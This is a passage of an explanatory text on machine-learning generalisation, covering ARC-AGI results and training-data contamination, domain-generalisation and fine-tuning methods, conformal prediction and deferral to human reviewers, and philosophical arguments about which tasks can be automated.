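Some of the ARC-AGI results seem to reflect skill gained from training data rather than an ability to learn new kinds of task. Cognizant's network trained only on ARC puzzles and solved 76% of ARC-AGI-1, but about 17% of ARC-AGI-2. Vakde's network solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1 and 7% of ARC-AGI-2. Vakde points out that every concept needed for the ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles, so a network can do well by recombining familiar concepts. *ARC Prize 2025* also warned that reasoning models' scores depended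 on how well their training covered the relevant knowledge, and that this created new forms of contamination. A model can gain an advantage by practising on thousands of similar puzzles, even if it never sees a test puzzle.

The same may be true of some ARC-AGI-3 scores. Training for Opus 5 continued after the format became public, and Anthropic has not explained the model's jump to 30.2%. The researcher Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, his private collection of puzzle games, where it improved on Opus 4.8 far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, which looks more like recognising the rules than discovering them. It did worse than Opus 4.8 in another game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks the results are consistent with training on games of the same type, although his test can't identify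 what data Anthropic used.

Practice of this kind can't fully explain the later scores. It can teach a model how puzzle games usually work and how to explore them, but the model still has to find the rules and goal of each hidden game by playing it. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. That is strong evidence against the claim that neural networks can only repeat tasks from their training data. The games are still a favourable setting, because they respond immediately to every action and mistakes do no lasting harm.

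A perfect score also doesn't show that a system is as intelligent as a person by Chollet's definition. The benchmark counts the actions a system takes within a game, but his formula also counts everything it learned beforehand. A model trained on much of the web and on large numbers of practice games brings far more experience to a new game than a person does, even if both then need 50 moves. An engineer automating a new task may care mainly about the number of moves, since the developer has already paid for the training, but the earlier experience matters a great deal in judging how far a system can generalise beyond its training data.

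Unlike the games, the mathematical problems are a familiar kind of task. The model has been trained to write proofs and can use a checker to discard failed attempts. Its success could come from combining known methods on a scale no person could manage. According to Faisal, the organisers of ARC Prize take a similar view, that the year's models can work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has stated them formally. People also prove many theorems by combining known methods, so this explanation doesn't make the results less real. But it does limit what they imply about work in which nobody has stated the problem or can check the answer.

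Root.cz reports that many of the new results share a mathematical framework based on the geometry of tensors, and suggests that AI is now creating general tools as well as solving single problems. If specialists confirm that the framework is new, it would be the best evidence so far that a system has gone beyond recombining known methods. A Lean check can't show whether the framework is new, so people have to understand the proofs to decide.

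ARC Prize plans to test this ability directly in ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to release in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal says it will target the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require a system to create new ideas and not only apply existing ones. This benchmark will be harder to score than earlier versions because its designers will have to recognise good ideas that they did not think of themselves.

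## Making a system more robust and having it defer on unfamiliar inputs

If a tumour detector loses accuracy at a new hospital, an engineer can train it differently or have it pass unfamiliar slides to a pathologist, which is called deferral. Every such change to training assumes something about how the new slides relate to the old ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, point out that nobody can test these assumptions beforehand, which is a good reason to plan for deferral as well.

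### Adding data and altering it

The first thing to try is training on more data of the kind the system will receive in use. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to label a small set of them.

When engineers can't get new data, they use augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the examples, such as cropped, mirrored or recoloured pictures. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz think of this as removing features, since a network trained on the same slide in many random tints can't rely on the tint. The method works if the engineer has correctly guessed what will vary between sites and the alteration doesn't change the right answer. Mirroring is harmless for photographs of cows, but it would teach a network that classifies road signs to treat left and right arrows alike.

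### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, the engineer can give more weight to the training examples that will become more common in use. With ℓ(x) for the average loss on input x,

$$\sum_x p_{\text{use}}(x)\,\ell(x) = \sum_x p_{\text{train}}(x)\,\frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}\,\ell(x)$$

so weighting each training example by p_use(x)/p_train(x) gives the expected loss in use. Where p_train(x) is zero, the fraction is undefined.

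The method already becomes unreliable when p_train(x) is merely small. If 100 of 10,000 training examples are of a rare kind that will make up half the cases in use, each of them gets a weight of 50 and each of the others about 0.5. A standard measure of how many equally weighted examples this is worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which comes to about 400 here. The engineer has 10,000 examples, but her estimate of the loss is about as noisy as one from 400.

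Another problem is that the effect of the weights can fade as a deep network trains. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tried weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a significant effect early in training, but after enough training most of the ratios gave results indistinguishable from no weighting. Roughly speaking, a large network eventually fits every training example, and multiplying a loss near zero by 50 still gives a loss near zero. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later worked out the theory. A penalty on large parameters restores some of the effect, but then the strength of the penalty partly determines how much the weights matter, and it isn't clear how an engineer should choose that strength.

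### Training for the worst group

An engineer who doesn't know the future proportions can instead train for the group with the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\,[\ell(\theta; x, y)]$$

Here P_g is the distribution of cases in group g. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tried this by training a network to classify hair as blond or dark in 162,770 photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the pictures showed blond men. Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 94.8% on new pictures but 41.1% in the worst group. Training for the worst group also gave a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%, because the network had fitted practically every training picture in every group, so no group had a high training loss left to reduce.

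The method worked once Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early. Accuracy in the worst group rose to 88.3%, and the average fell only to 91.8%. Ordinary training that stopped early got just 25.0% in the worst group, so early stopping alone doesn't explain the improvement. A network that can't fit all the training data will get some examples wrong, and with ordinary training those errors fall in the small groups.

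This method requires the engineer to know which groups matter and to record the group of every training example. It protects against changes in the proportions of those groups, but not against new groups, such as a hospital that contributed no training data.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed finding shortcuts by comparing data from different sites. Cows might stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one site and 90% of those from another. The link between grass and cows varies between the sites, unlike the link between a cow's shape and the label. Shuffling the pictures together hides this difference.

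Their method treats a network as a part Φ that computes features and a final classifier w that turns features into an answer. It looks for features such that one classifier is the best possible choice at every training site. In the practical version, Φ produces the whole output and w is just the number 1, and training minimises

$$\sum_{e}\Big[\,L_e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w}\,L_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|_{w=1}\big\|^2\Big]$$

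where L_e is the average loss at site e and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when scaling the output slightly up or down would not reduce the loss at that site. If a network relies on grass, the best scaling differs between countries, so it can't satisfy the condition in both.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on coloured digits that the network had to sort into 0–4 and 5–9. They changed a quarter of the labels at random, which limited accuracy from shape alone to 75%. The colour agreed with the label 80% of the time at one training site and 90% at the other, but only 10% of the time in the test. Ordinary training reached 87.4% on the training sites but 17.1% on the test, because the network relied on colour. Invariant risk minimisation reached 70.8% on the training sites and 66.9% on the test. A network given grey digits got 73.0% on the test, so the method recovered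 most of the possible accuracy without an instruction to ignore colour.

The method needs the shortcut to be stronger at some training sites than at others. If cows stood on grass 90% of the time in every country, grass would look as stable a cue as the animal's shape. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that, without further assumptions, there is no reason to expect the method to work on inputs that none of the training sites could produce.

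### DomainBed and later checks

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for generalising to new sites, but had tested them on different networks and chosen the settings in different ways. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare the methods under equal conditions. It contained seven image datasets and nine methods, including ordinary training on the pooled data from all sites. For each method, they held out one site at a time, trained networks with 20 random choices of settings, and repeated everything three times, for a total of 45,900 networks.

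Ordinary training averaged 67.0% on the held-out sites, compared with 67.2% for the best alternative and 66.0% for invariant risk minimisation. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made that comparison. They suspect this was because they used a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning, which might have helped the other methods too. They also question their own datasets, since it is unclear why a network that has seen only photographs should recognise cartoons.

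Later studies report more mixed results. Dong, Li and colleagues trained 7,402 networks on combinations of video, sound, text and vibration for *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026). *AI Domain Generalization Improves Cross-Scanner Accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a test of six methods on medical images from scanners absent from the training data.

| Study | Task at a new site | Ordinary training | Best special method |
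|---|---|---|---|
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | Seven image datasets | 67.0 | 67.2 |
| Dong and colleagues | Judging sentiment | 65.6 | 66.6 |
| Dong and colleagues | Naming kitchen actions from video and sound | 59.8 | 64.9 |
| Dong and colleagues | Diagnosing faults in motors | 69.9 | 78.2 |
| Yesil | Grading prostate cancer | 61.3 | 67.8 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers, except in the last row, which gives the AUC multiplied by 100. Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal, which fits the sentiment task better than the motors. But the last column overstates what an engineer could expect from the special methods, because it shows only the best one in each row, and she would have to choose a method before seeing the results. The method that did best on the kitchen videos in the table came last on the motors, below ordinary training. Even the best method on the motors scored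 far below the 99.9% that a network reached when it trained on data from the test site.

Choosing well among trained networks may matter more than the training method. On DomainBed's version of the coloured digits, invariant risk minimisation scored 51.8% and ordinary training scored 52.0% when the researchers chose settings using data from the training sites. When they used data from the test site, the scores rose to 70.2% and 58.5%. Invariant risk minimisation could find the right features, but the researchers could not tell from the training data which settings made it do so.

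Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, found the same problem in more than 410,000 experiments on recognising activities such as walking and climbing stairs from a phone's motion sensors. Alternative training objectives rarely beat ordinary training consistently, though combinations of several changes often did better than any one of them. With the fullest combinations, choosing a network by its score on the training sites captured 53% of the available gain on a new dataset, and only 26% when the phone was on a different part of the body. An engineer often could not reliably identify the good networks from these scores. A modest set of labelled cases from the new site would help her choose, provided she keeps other cases for the final test. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends testing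 on several new sites, because it is harder to tune a network to all of them by accident.

Pooling the data is known to work less well when the right answer to the same input differs between sites. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) proves that in this case a network can do better if it also receives information about the site. This takes little effort, so it is worth trying before more elaborate methods.

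### Fine-tuning a pretrained model without damaging it

Most engineers now start from a large pretrained model, and fine-tuning can make such a model worse at new sites. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) tested an open version of CLIP on five of the DomainBed datasets. Its average accuracy on the held-out sites was 71.5% without fine-tuning and 65.5% after ordinary fine-tuning on the other sites.

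Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain how this happens. Fine-tuning usually adds a new final layer with random parameters. The early errors come mostly from that layer, but training also changes the features underneath it. The features of inputs like the training examples change a lot, while those of unfamiliar inputs change less, so the final layer ends up matched to features that unfamiliar inputs don't have. Training the final layer alone before fine-tuning everything gave better accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar data. This doesn't always repair the damage, though. In the tests by Teterwak and colleagues, it raised the average only from 65.5% to 66.3%.

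Weight averaging is a stronger remedy. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) combines the original parameters θ₀ and the fine-tuned ones θ₁ into

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

with α between 0 and 1. Averaging the parameters of two unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense. It works here because fine-tuning starts from θ₀, and accuracy stays high all along the straight line between the two. The combined model is more accurate under shift than the fine-tuned one, keeps most of its accuracy on ordinary data, and costs nothing extra to run. *MERGETUNE* (2026), which introduces a newer method of merging models, still got its best average accuracy under shift by adding this step.

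Teterwak and colleagues also divided the test images by how closely the pretrained model linked each one to its correct label before fine-tuning. On the well-learned images, the best method scored 84.7%. On the poorly learned ones, the best method scored 57.2%, ordinary fine-tuning scored 47.0%, and a model trained on examples from every site scored 75.8%. Averaging the parameters over a single training run accounted for six points of improvement on the poorly learned images. The methods therefore mostly preserve what the model learned in pretraining, and help much less with images it never learned to recognise.

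### Adapting during use

Test-time adaptation keeps adjusting a network while it is in use, without being given the correct answers. A common method changes the parameters to make the network's predictions on each new batch of inputs more confident. This helps if most of the predictions are right, because the changes then mostly reinforce correct answers.

According to *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), the good results often come from mild conditions, in which each batch contains one kind of shift and a random mix of labels. Under a severe shift, the network may collapse and confidently give every input the same label. *ADVMEM* (2025) reports severe drops for most methods when successive inputs resemble each other, as video frames do. The best method also depends on the kind of shift. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) found that methods which adjust a network's normalisation layers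 do well on corrupted images but are less competitive on natural shifts. Engineers who use any of these methods should keep the original parameters so they can restore them if one label begins to dominate.

### Reinforcement learning or imitation

For language models, the choice of fine-tuning method may affect robustness. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared imitation of correct answers with reinforcement learning. In one task, a model learned to navigate using compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while imitation lowered it to 1.3%. The effects were similar but smaller in a card game where the values of the face cards changed after training. Some imitation before reinforcement learning was still useful, because it taught the model to answer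 in a format that the verifier could score.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) disputes the general conclusion, attributing much of the failure to training on a single fixed instruction, which a model can learn to ignore. When the instructions varied and the demonstrations included the reasoning, imitation matched or beat reinforcement learning on the card game and on a box-pushing puzzle. This agrees with Li and Webb's finding that varied training data discourages shortcuts. Reinforcement learning can also generalise poorly. In the model that Liu and colleagues studied, practice on household tasks more than halved shopping success. But reinforcement learning probably preserves more of a model's earlier skill, because the model learns from its own attempts and its behaviour usually changes less.

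Researchers also dispute whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problems they solved at least once. The trained models solved more with a few attempts, but the original models overtook them with hundreds. Suppose, for example, that out of 100 problems the original model has a 5% chance of solving each of 90, the trained model has a 95% chance of solving each of 70, and neither can solve any others. With one attempt at each problem, the original model solves 4.5 on average and the trained model 66.5. With 256 attempts, the original model almost certainly solves all 90 and the trained model 70.

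One reply is that a model can reach a right answer by wrong reasoning, especially in hundreds of attempts at a problem with a short numerical answer. When Wen and colleagues (2025) also required correct reasoning, the original models lost their advantage. *ProRL* (2025) trained a small model for much longer on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model failed on every attempt. So the claim that reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable is probably too strong, although it seems to describe many short training runs well.

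An engineer may not need to settle this, because raising the success rate from 5% to 95% makes a useless system useful, whether or not the change counts as a new ability. But if the original model never succeeds in several hundred attempts, she should collect demonstrations first.

### Why confidence is an imperfect warning

A system that defers needs some measure of which cases it is likely to get wrong. The simplest is the network's own confidence. A classifier computes a score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

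$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The system then defers whenever the largest probability is below a threshold.

This catches many unfamiliar cases, helped by the fact that predictions tend to drift towards a cautious constant, as Kang and colleagues found. But a network can be confident and wrong. Beyond the training data, a ReLU network's scores eventually continue in straight lines, so the gap between the two highest usually keeps growing. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives a confidence of 88%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. Shortcuts cause the same problem much closer to the training data. A network that has learned to recognise cows by the grass will label a camel in a meadow as a cow with high confidence. The probabilities also have to add up to one over the classes the network was trained on, so a disease missing from the list can't receive any.

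Other detectors measure how far the network's internal features for a case lie from those for the training examples, or compare several networks that started from different random numbers. Such networks tend to differ most on unfamiliar data, so disagreement between them is a useful sign. But if they all learned the same shortcut, they will give the same wrong answer. Training for accuracy at new sites doesn't ensure good detection either. Dong and colleagues found that some methods that raised accuracy made the networks' warnings less trustworthy.

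No detector can work for every kind of unfamiliar input. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Zhen Fang, Yixuan Li and colleagues (2022) proved that a system trained only on familiar examples can't reliably learn the best rule for recognising unfamiliar ones if the two overlap. Whether to flag an input that could belong to either group depends on how often unfamiliar cases look like that, and the training data contain no information about this. They also proved that learning is possible under certain conditions, such as in some settings where the two groups are separate and the range of possible inputs is limited. A company that wants to catch blurred scans and scans of the wrong body part can collect examples of both and test its detector on them, but it can't test the detector on every possible kind of unusual input.

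### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns confidence scores into a guarantee. The engineer takes n labelled cases that she did not use in training and gives each a score s, equal to 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the correct answer. To be right at least 90% of the time with 999 such cases, she finds the 900th smallest score. For a new case, the system lists every answer whose own score is no higher than that. If the 900th score is 0.7, it lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%. In general, with q as the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score,

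$$P\big(s_{\text{new}} \le q\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

which means that the list contains the right answer with a probability of at least 1 − α.

The proof requires only exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 1,000 cases, old and new, is equally probable. The new case is then equally likely to have any rank, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 900 lowest. This holds for a network of any design, even a bad one, though a bad one will produce long lists. A natural rule is to act when the list has exactly one answer and to defer otherwise.

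Moving to a new hospital breaks exchangeability, and the guarantee fails without warning. Importance weights can restore it under covariate shift, but inputs that never occurred in training remain a problem. The guarantee also holds only on average over all cases. If 95% of cases are familiar and their lists are right 92.5% of the time, lists for the other 5% could be right only 42.5% of the time and the total would still be 90%. The guarantee also doesn't hold separately for cases where the list contains a single answer, which are the ones on which the system acts alone.

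### What deferral gains

In the following example, 500 of 10,000 cases are unfamiliar. The system errs on 2% of familiar cases and 40% of unfamiliar ones. The detector flags 80% of the unfamiliar cases and, by mistake, 5% of the familiar ones.

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Errors without deferral | 190 | 200 | 390 |
| Cases deferred | 475 | 400 | 875 |
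| Cases answered | 9,025 | 100 | 9,125 |
| Errors in answered cases | about 180 | 40 | about 220 |

Deferring 875 cases to people, fewer than 9% of the total, prevents about 170 errors. Deferring the same number at random would have prevented only about 34. Most of the remaining errors are on familiar cases, so a better detector could remove at most another 40. Further progress has to come from a more accurate network.

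The people who receive the deferred cases also make mistakes. If they get 5% wrong, they add about 44 errors, bringing the total to about 264. If they get more than about 19% wrong, deferral causes more errors than it prevents. This can happen when unfamiliar cases are hard for everyone, or when a reviewer who sees hundreds of false alarms stops paying attention. The calculation also assumes that the 100 unfamiliar cases the detector misses are no harder than those it catches. The detector misses them because they look familiar, so they may well be harder.

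The benefit depends on how common unfamiliar cases are. If only 50 in 10,000 cases are unfamiliar, the same detector defers about 538 cases to avoid about 26 errors, or about 21 deferrals per error avoided instead of five. An engineer who knows the cost of a review and of an error can use them to set the threshold. If a review costs £5, an error costs £100, and reviewers are nearly always right, the system should defer any case with more than a 5% chance of error.

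### Monitoring and retraining

Once the system is in use, tracking the share of cases it defers is a quick way to check for changes in the inputs, and it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. In the example, this share would rise from 8.75% to 12.5% if unfamiliar cases became twice as common. The engineer can also train a small classifier to tell this month's inputs from the training data. If the classifier can do this easily, the inputs have changed, though the change may be harmless.

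Neither check will reveal concept shift, because both depend only on the inputs. So the engineer also needs experts to judge a random sample of the cases the system answered itself, without seeing its answers. With an error rate of 2.4%, a sample of 400 should contain about 10 errors, give or take three. If the rate doubles, the sample should contain about 19, which is usually enough to notice. A sample of 50 would seldom show the difference.

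People answer the deferred cases, which makes those cases useful training data. But they are mostly unusual, and a network trained on them without adjustment would learn the wrong frequencies for each kind of case. Importance weighting can correct this because the engineer knows how likely each case was to be judged by experts. If experts judged 400 of the 9,125 cases the system answered and all 875 it deferred, each of the 400 should count about 23 times as much as each deferred case.

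D'Amour and colleagues showed that a retrained network can behave differently from the old one under shift, even if its ordinary test score is unchanged. The engineer therefore has to repeat the tests on held-out sites, reset the detector's threshold and recalculate the conformal scores, since the old values were calculated from the old network. For the first few weeks, she can run both versions on the same cases and send any on which they disagree to an expert.

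## Arguments about which tasks can be automated in principle

Tests and monitoring show an engineer how well a particular system does a task. If it fails, she still has to decide whether a better one could succeed. General arguments about this support three different claims, which people often confuse. The first is that no system could do the task. The second is that no system trained in the same way could do it, which leaves open whether another method would work. The third is that no one will collect the necessary data, which is a forecast about costs that anyone willing to pay for the data could prove wrong.

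A task can be hard for one learning method and easy for another. Suppose a panel has 100 switches, and a lamp is lit whenever an even number of switches in a secret group of about 50 are up. A small network could compute this rule, but the usual training almost never finds it. A guess that is wrong about only one switch in the group predicts the lamp correctly only half the time, so its accuracy doesn't show that it is nearly right. Ordinary algebra can identify the group from little more than 100 random examples. A network can also learn the rule if each example shows, after every switch, whether the number of secret-group switches up so far is odd or even, because it then has only one small step to learn.

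### The brain as a physical system

The broadest argument for automation runs as follows.

1. Human brains, with their bodies, do all the tasks that people are paid to do.
2. A brain is a physical system, and nothing outside physics contributes to its work.
3. A machine could reproduce whatever in that system is needed for a task.
4. Therefore some possible machine could do any task that a person can do.

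Someone who believes that the mind is not physical will reject the second premise. People who accept it disagree about the third. The third premise doesn't require copying the brain, since chess programs beat human champions without reproducing their neurons.

The conclusion is of limited use to an engineer, because it would be true even if the only such machine had to be grown from living cells. It also leaves open whether training on data would produce one, since evolution shaped the brain and each brain keeps learning throughout life. The argument is a good reply to the claim that no system could do the task, but it does not refute the other two claims.

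*Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (Against Professional Philosophy, 2025) sets out one objection to the third premise, which uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Suppose a machine M could establish everything that an ideal mathematician can about statements of the form "every whole number passes this check". Gödel's method constructs a statement of this kind that M can't establish, but that is true if all of M's results are true. The mathematician trusts M's results, so she can see that the statement is true. She therefore knows something M can't establish, and since M could have been any machine, she is not a machine.

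The construction is sound, but the argument also assumes a mathematician who never endorses a false statement, or who is at least entitled to trust M. Mechanists reply that people make mistakes. A real mathematician shown millions of lines of code that supposedly matched her own mind also could not know that the code never erred. Even if the argument worked, it would concern statements that hardly any paid task involves.

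### What universal approximation guarantees

A second argument for wide automation starts from a theorem about networks.

1. Doing a task means producing the right output for each input, so a task is a function.
2. A large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as anyone wants.
3. Therefore a network can learn any task.

George Cybenko and others proved versions of the theorem from 1989 onwards. Let f be a continuous function on a closed and bounded region K of inputs, and let σ be any continuous function that is not a polynomial, such as the ReLU. Then for every ε above zero there are a number of units N and parameters a, w and b such that

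$$\left|\,f(x)-\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x+b_i)\right|<\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } x \text{ in } K$$

A network with one hidden layer can come within ε of f everywhere in K. For x² between −3 and 3, thirty line segments of equal width, with their endpoints on the curve, keep the error within 0.01. But the theorem does not apply outside K, where the network that Rocha and colleagues fitted to x² was badly wrong.

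The theorem also doesn't imply that training will find the right parameters, as the lamp puzzle shows, or that a feasible number of examples would be enough. If an engineer divides each of ten inputs into ten intervals, she gets ten billion cells. Learning a function that behaves independently in each cell would require examples from all of them. Real tasks are much more regular than that, but the theorem doesn't imply that they are.

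Polynomials can also approximate any continuous function on a closed interval, as Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885, but nobody takes this as evidence that polynomials can automate people's jobs. The universal approximation theorem refutes the claim that networks have too simple a form to represent some continuous task. It does not show that a network can learn that task from data.

### Know-how that nobody can write down

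The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the classic case against automation in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972).

1. Skilled people act on know-how that nobody can write out completely as rules.
2. A computer can do only what its programmers have written out as rules.
3. Therefore a computer can't match skilled people.

Dreyfus supported the first premise by pointing out that every rule needs further rules about when it applies. A rule to brake when a child is near the road needs an exception for a child behind a fence, and then an exception for a fence with an open gate.

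The second premise described the AI of Dreyfus's time fairly well, but it is false of neural networks. A network follows fixed rules of arithmetic, yet nobody has to write a rule for recognising cats. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later accepted that networks escape the original objection, but they doubted that a network would generalise from examples as people do unless it shared people's bodies, needs and sense of what matters. This doubt supports only the claim "no system trained this way could". Shortcuts are the kind of failure they had in mind. For example, the star-and-moon network learned position because nothing in its training made shape matter more.

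The ARC-AGI-3 games have weakened this doubt but not removed it. Programs without bodies worked out the goals of games they had never seen, but the designers built those games from a small set of ideas, such as objects and counting, and tasks in a workplace are not limited in this way.

In 2014 the economist David Autor applied a similar idea to work. He called it Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who had remarked that we know more than we can tell. Programmers have to state the steps of a task before a computer can do it, but people can't state how they recognise a face or persuade a customer. Autor used this to explain why computers had taken over routine work, such as bookkeeping, more easily than management or cleaning. He wrote that companies can get round the problem by simplifying a task's surroundings until stated rules are enough, as they do in warehouses,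 or by using machine learning, though he found its results uneven at the time.

*Tacit knowledge and future work debate* attributes to him the stronger claim that machines would never completely replace people's capacity to generate and maintain tacit knowledge. It also raises the question of whether unwritten knowledge could be written down.

Learning from examples largely avoids that question, because a network needs the right answers but not an account of how people reach them. The success of language models has therefore refuted the premise that somebody must state the steps. But the examples have to contain the information that people act on, so what remains of Polanyi's paradox is a problem of collecting data. If an experienced nurse calls a doctor because a patient looks wrong, the hospital records the call and the patient's blood pressure, but not what she saw. A network trained on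 those records can't recover what she saw, however many records there are, although one trained on video of the ward might.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that a machine with human-level intelligence is mathematically impossible. The second edition (2025) keeps the same core argument. Philosophy News describes the book as a sort of spiritual descendant of Dreyfus's.

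1. Human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system.
2. Nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that allows it to operate inside a computer.
3. A machine with human-level intelligence would require such a model.
4. Therefore no machine can have human-level intelligence.

The third premise is mostly implicit. *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* (Simon, 2023) lists the seven features that Landgrebe and Smith ascribe to complex systems. The parts of such a system change over time, and how they interact depends on their kind. Several physical forces act at once. Averages over the system's possible states don't predict its path, and a supply of energy keeps it from settling down. Its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting. It is also chaotic, so small differences at the start can become large ones.

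Chaos sets a hard limit on prediction. If errors double every two days, measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately extends a forecast by only about 20 days. But people face the same limit, and Simon uses this to argue against the claim that human-level intelligence requires modelling the complex systems around us. He doubts that individuals cope with hurricanes or stock market crashes. To the extent that they do, they use rough approximations, including computer models, which a machine could use too.

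Simon also distinguishes two meanings of emulation. Predicting when a particular hurricane will reach land requires a close model of that hurricane, but simulating a realistic hurricane doesn't. Similarly, the brain's complexity may prevent anyone from copying a particular person, but a machine with human-level intelligence only has to be another intelligent system. He develops this argument in a longer reply, *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*. He adds that digital systems can also have many of the seven features. For example, a network's parameters change during training, and tiny differences can lead to different results.

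*Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) objects that Landgrebe and Smith have shown only a practical impossibility with current mathematics, and that a perfect model may not be necessary. Smith came close to conceding the first point in *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022), where he told the University at Buffalo that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. This is a reason to expect a long wait, but it doesn't show that the barriers can never be overcome. On the second point, Landgrebe and Smith deny that they ever required a perfect model. They think mathematics can't model even a foraging parrot well enough.

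The third premise is the weakest, and recent evidence counts most strongly against it. People built language models by fitting them to written text, without having to model a writer's brain. Landgrebe and Smith also argue that machines will not master human language, but this is hard to maintain now that the best models answer nearly all elementary questions correctly. They maintain that such models understand nothing. That may be true, but an employer who wants a contract summarised needs a correct summary, whether or not the model understands it, and their argument was supposed to show that a machine couldn't produce one reliably. Their warning about systems whose statistics keep changing still holds. It is similar to Gigerenzer's stable-world principle and also applies to human forecasters.

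### LeCun on language models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and one of the researchers behind the convex-hull study, thinks that machines will eventually match people but that language models won't. One of his arguments is that errors accumulate, as they do over the moves of the Tower of Hanoi. If a model has an independent 0.1% chance of making an error it can't recover from with each token it writes, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being right.

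The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. If the model notices and repairs 95% of its errors, the effective error rate falls to 0.005% and the chance of success after 1,000 tokens rises to 95%. Reasoning models often correct themselves, and the long proofs of 2026 would be very hard to explain if they couldn't. The premise that errors are irreversible is therefore much weaker than it was, though a system that acts in the world can still make mistakes it can't undo, such as deleting a file or sending an email.

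LeCun's other main argument is that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. At roughly two megabytes a second, the child's eyes have taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes in that time, comparable to all the text used to train a large language model. He proposes systems that learn from video to predict the consequences of actions.

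The byte counts are weak evidence because successive moments of vision are highly repetitive. The underlying point is stronger for plumbing than for tax advice, which mostly involves text and numbers. It is also an objection to one kind of training data, and developers can add video and robot data without giving up neural networks.

### Whether more data would be enough

The data-sufficiency argument is a bolder claim about present methods. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at Anthropic, made it in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, a May 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

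1. Present methods can teach a model any office task, given enough of the right data.
2. People can collect or make such data for most office tasks.
3. This costs much less than the wages it would replace.
4. Therefore most office work will be automated even if algorithms stop improving.

Douglas and Bricken expected this within five years, even if developers had to feed every task to the model separately. Douglas extended the reasoning to physical work. He thought robots lagged behind mainly because nobody had recorded people's movements on the scale at which programmers had put their code online.

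The company Mechanize has argued along the same lines. In 2025, models trained by reinforcement learning tended to do well on the tasks they had practised and poorly on others. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) call this "a data problem, not an algorithms problem". They compare it to trying to train GPT-4 in 1980, when no amount of computing power would have made up for the lack of available text. They propose training models first on recordings of professionals, then through practice in realistic simulated workplaces.

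Mechanize sells such environments to AI laboratories, so it profits if they believe environments are what is missing. *You Better Mechanize* quotes the company's launch statement, which puts American wages at about $18 trillion a year and calls the potential market "absurdly large". The statement lists Douglas and Patel among its investors, so Patel's objections to the argument go against his financial interest.

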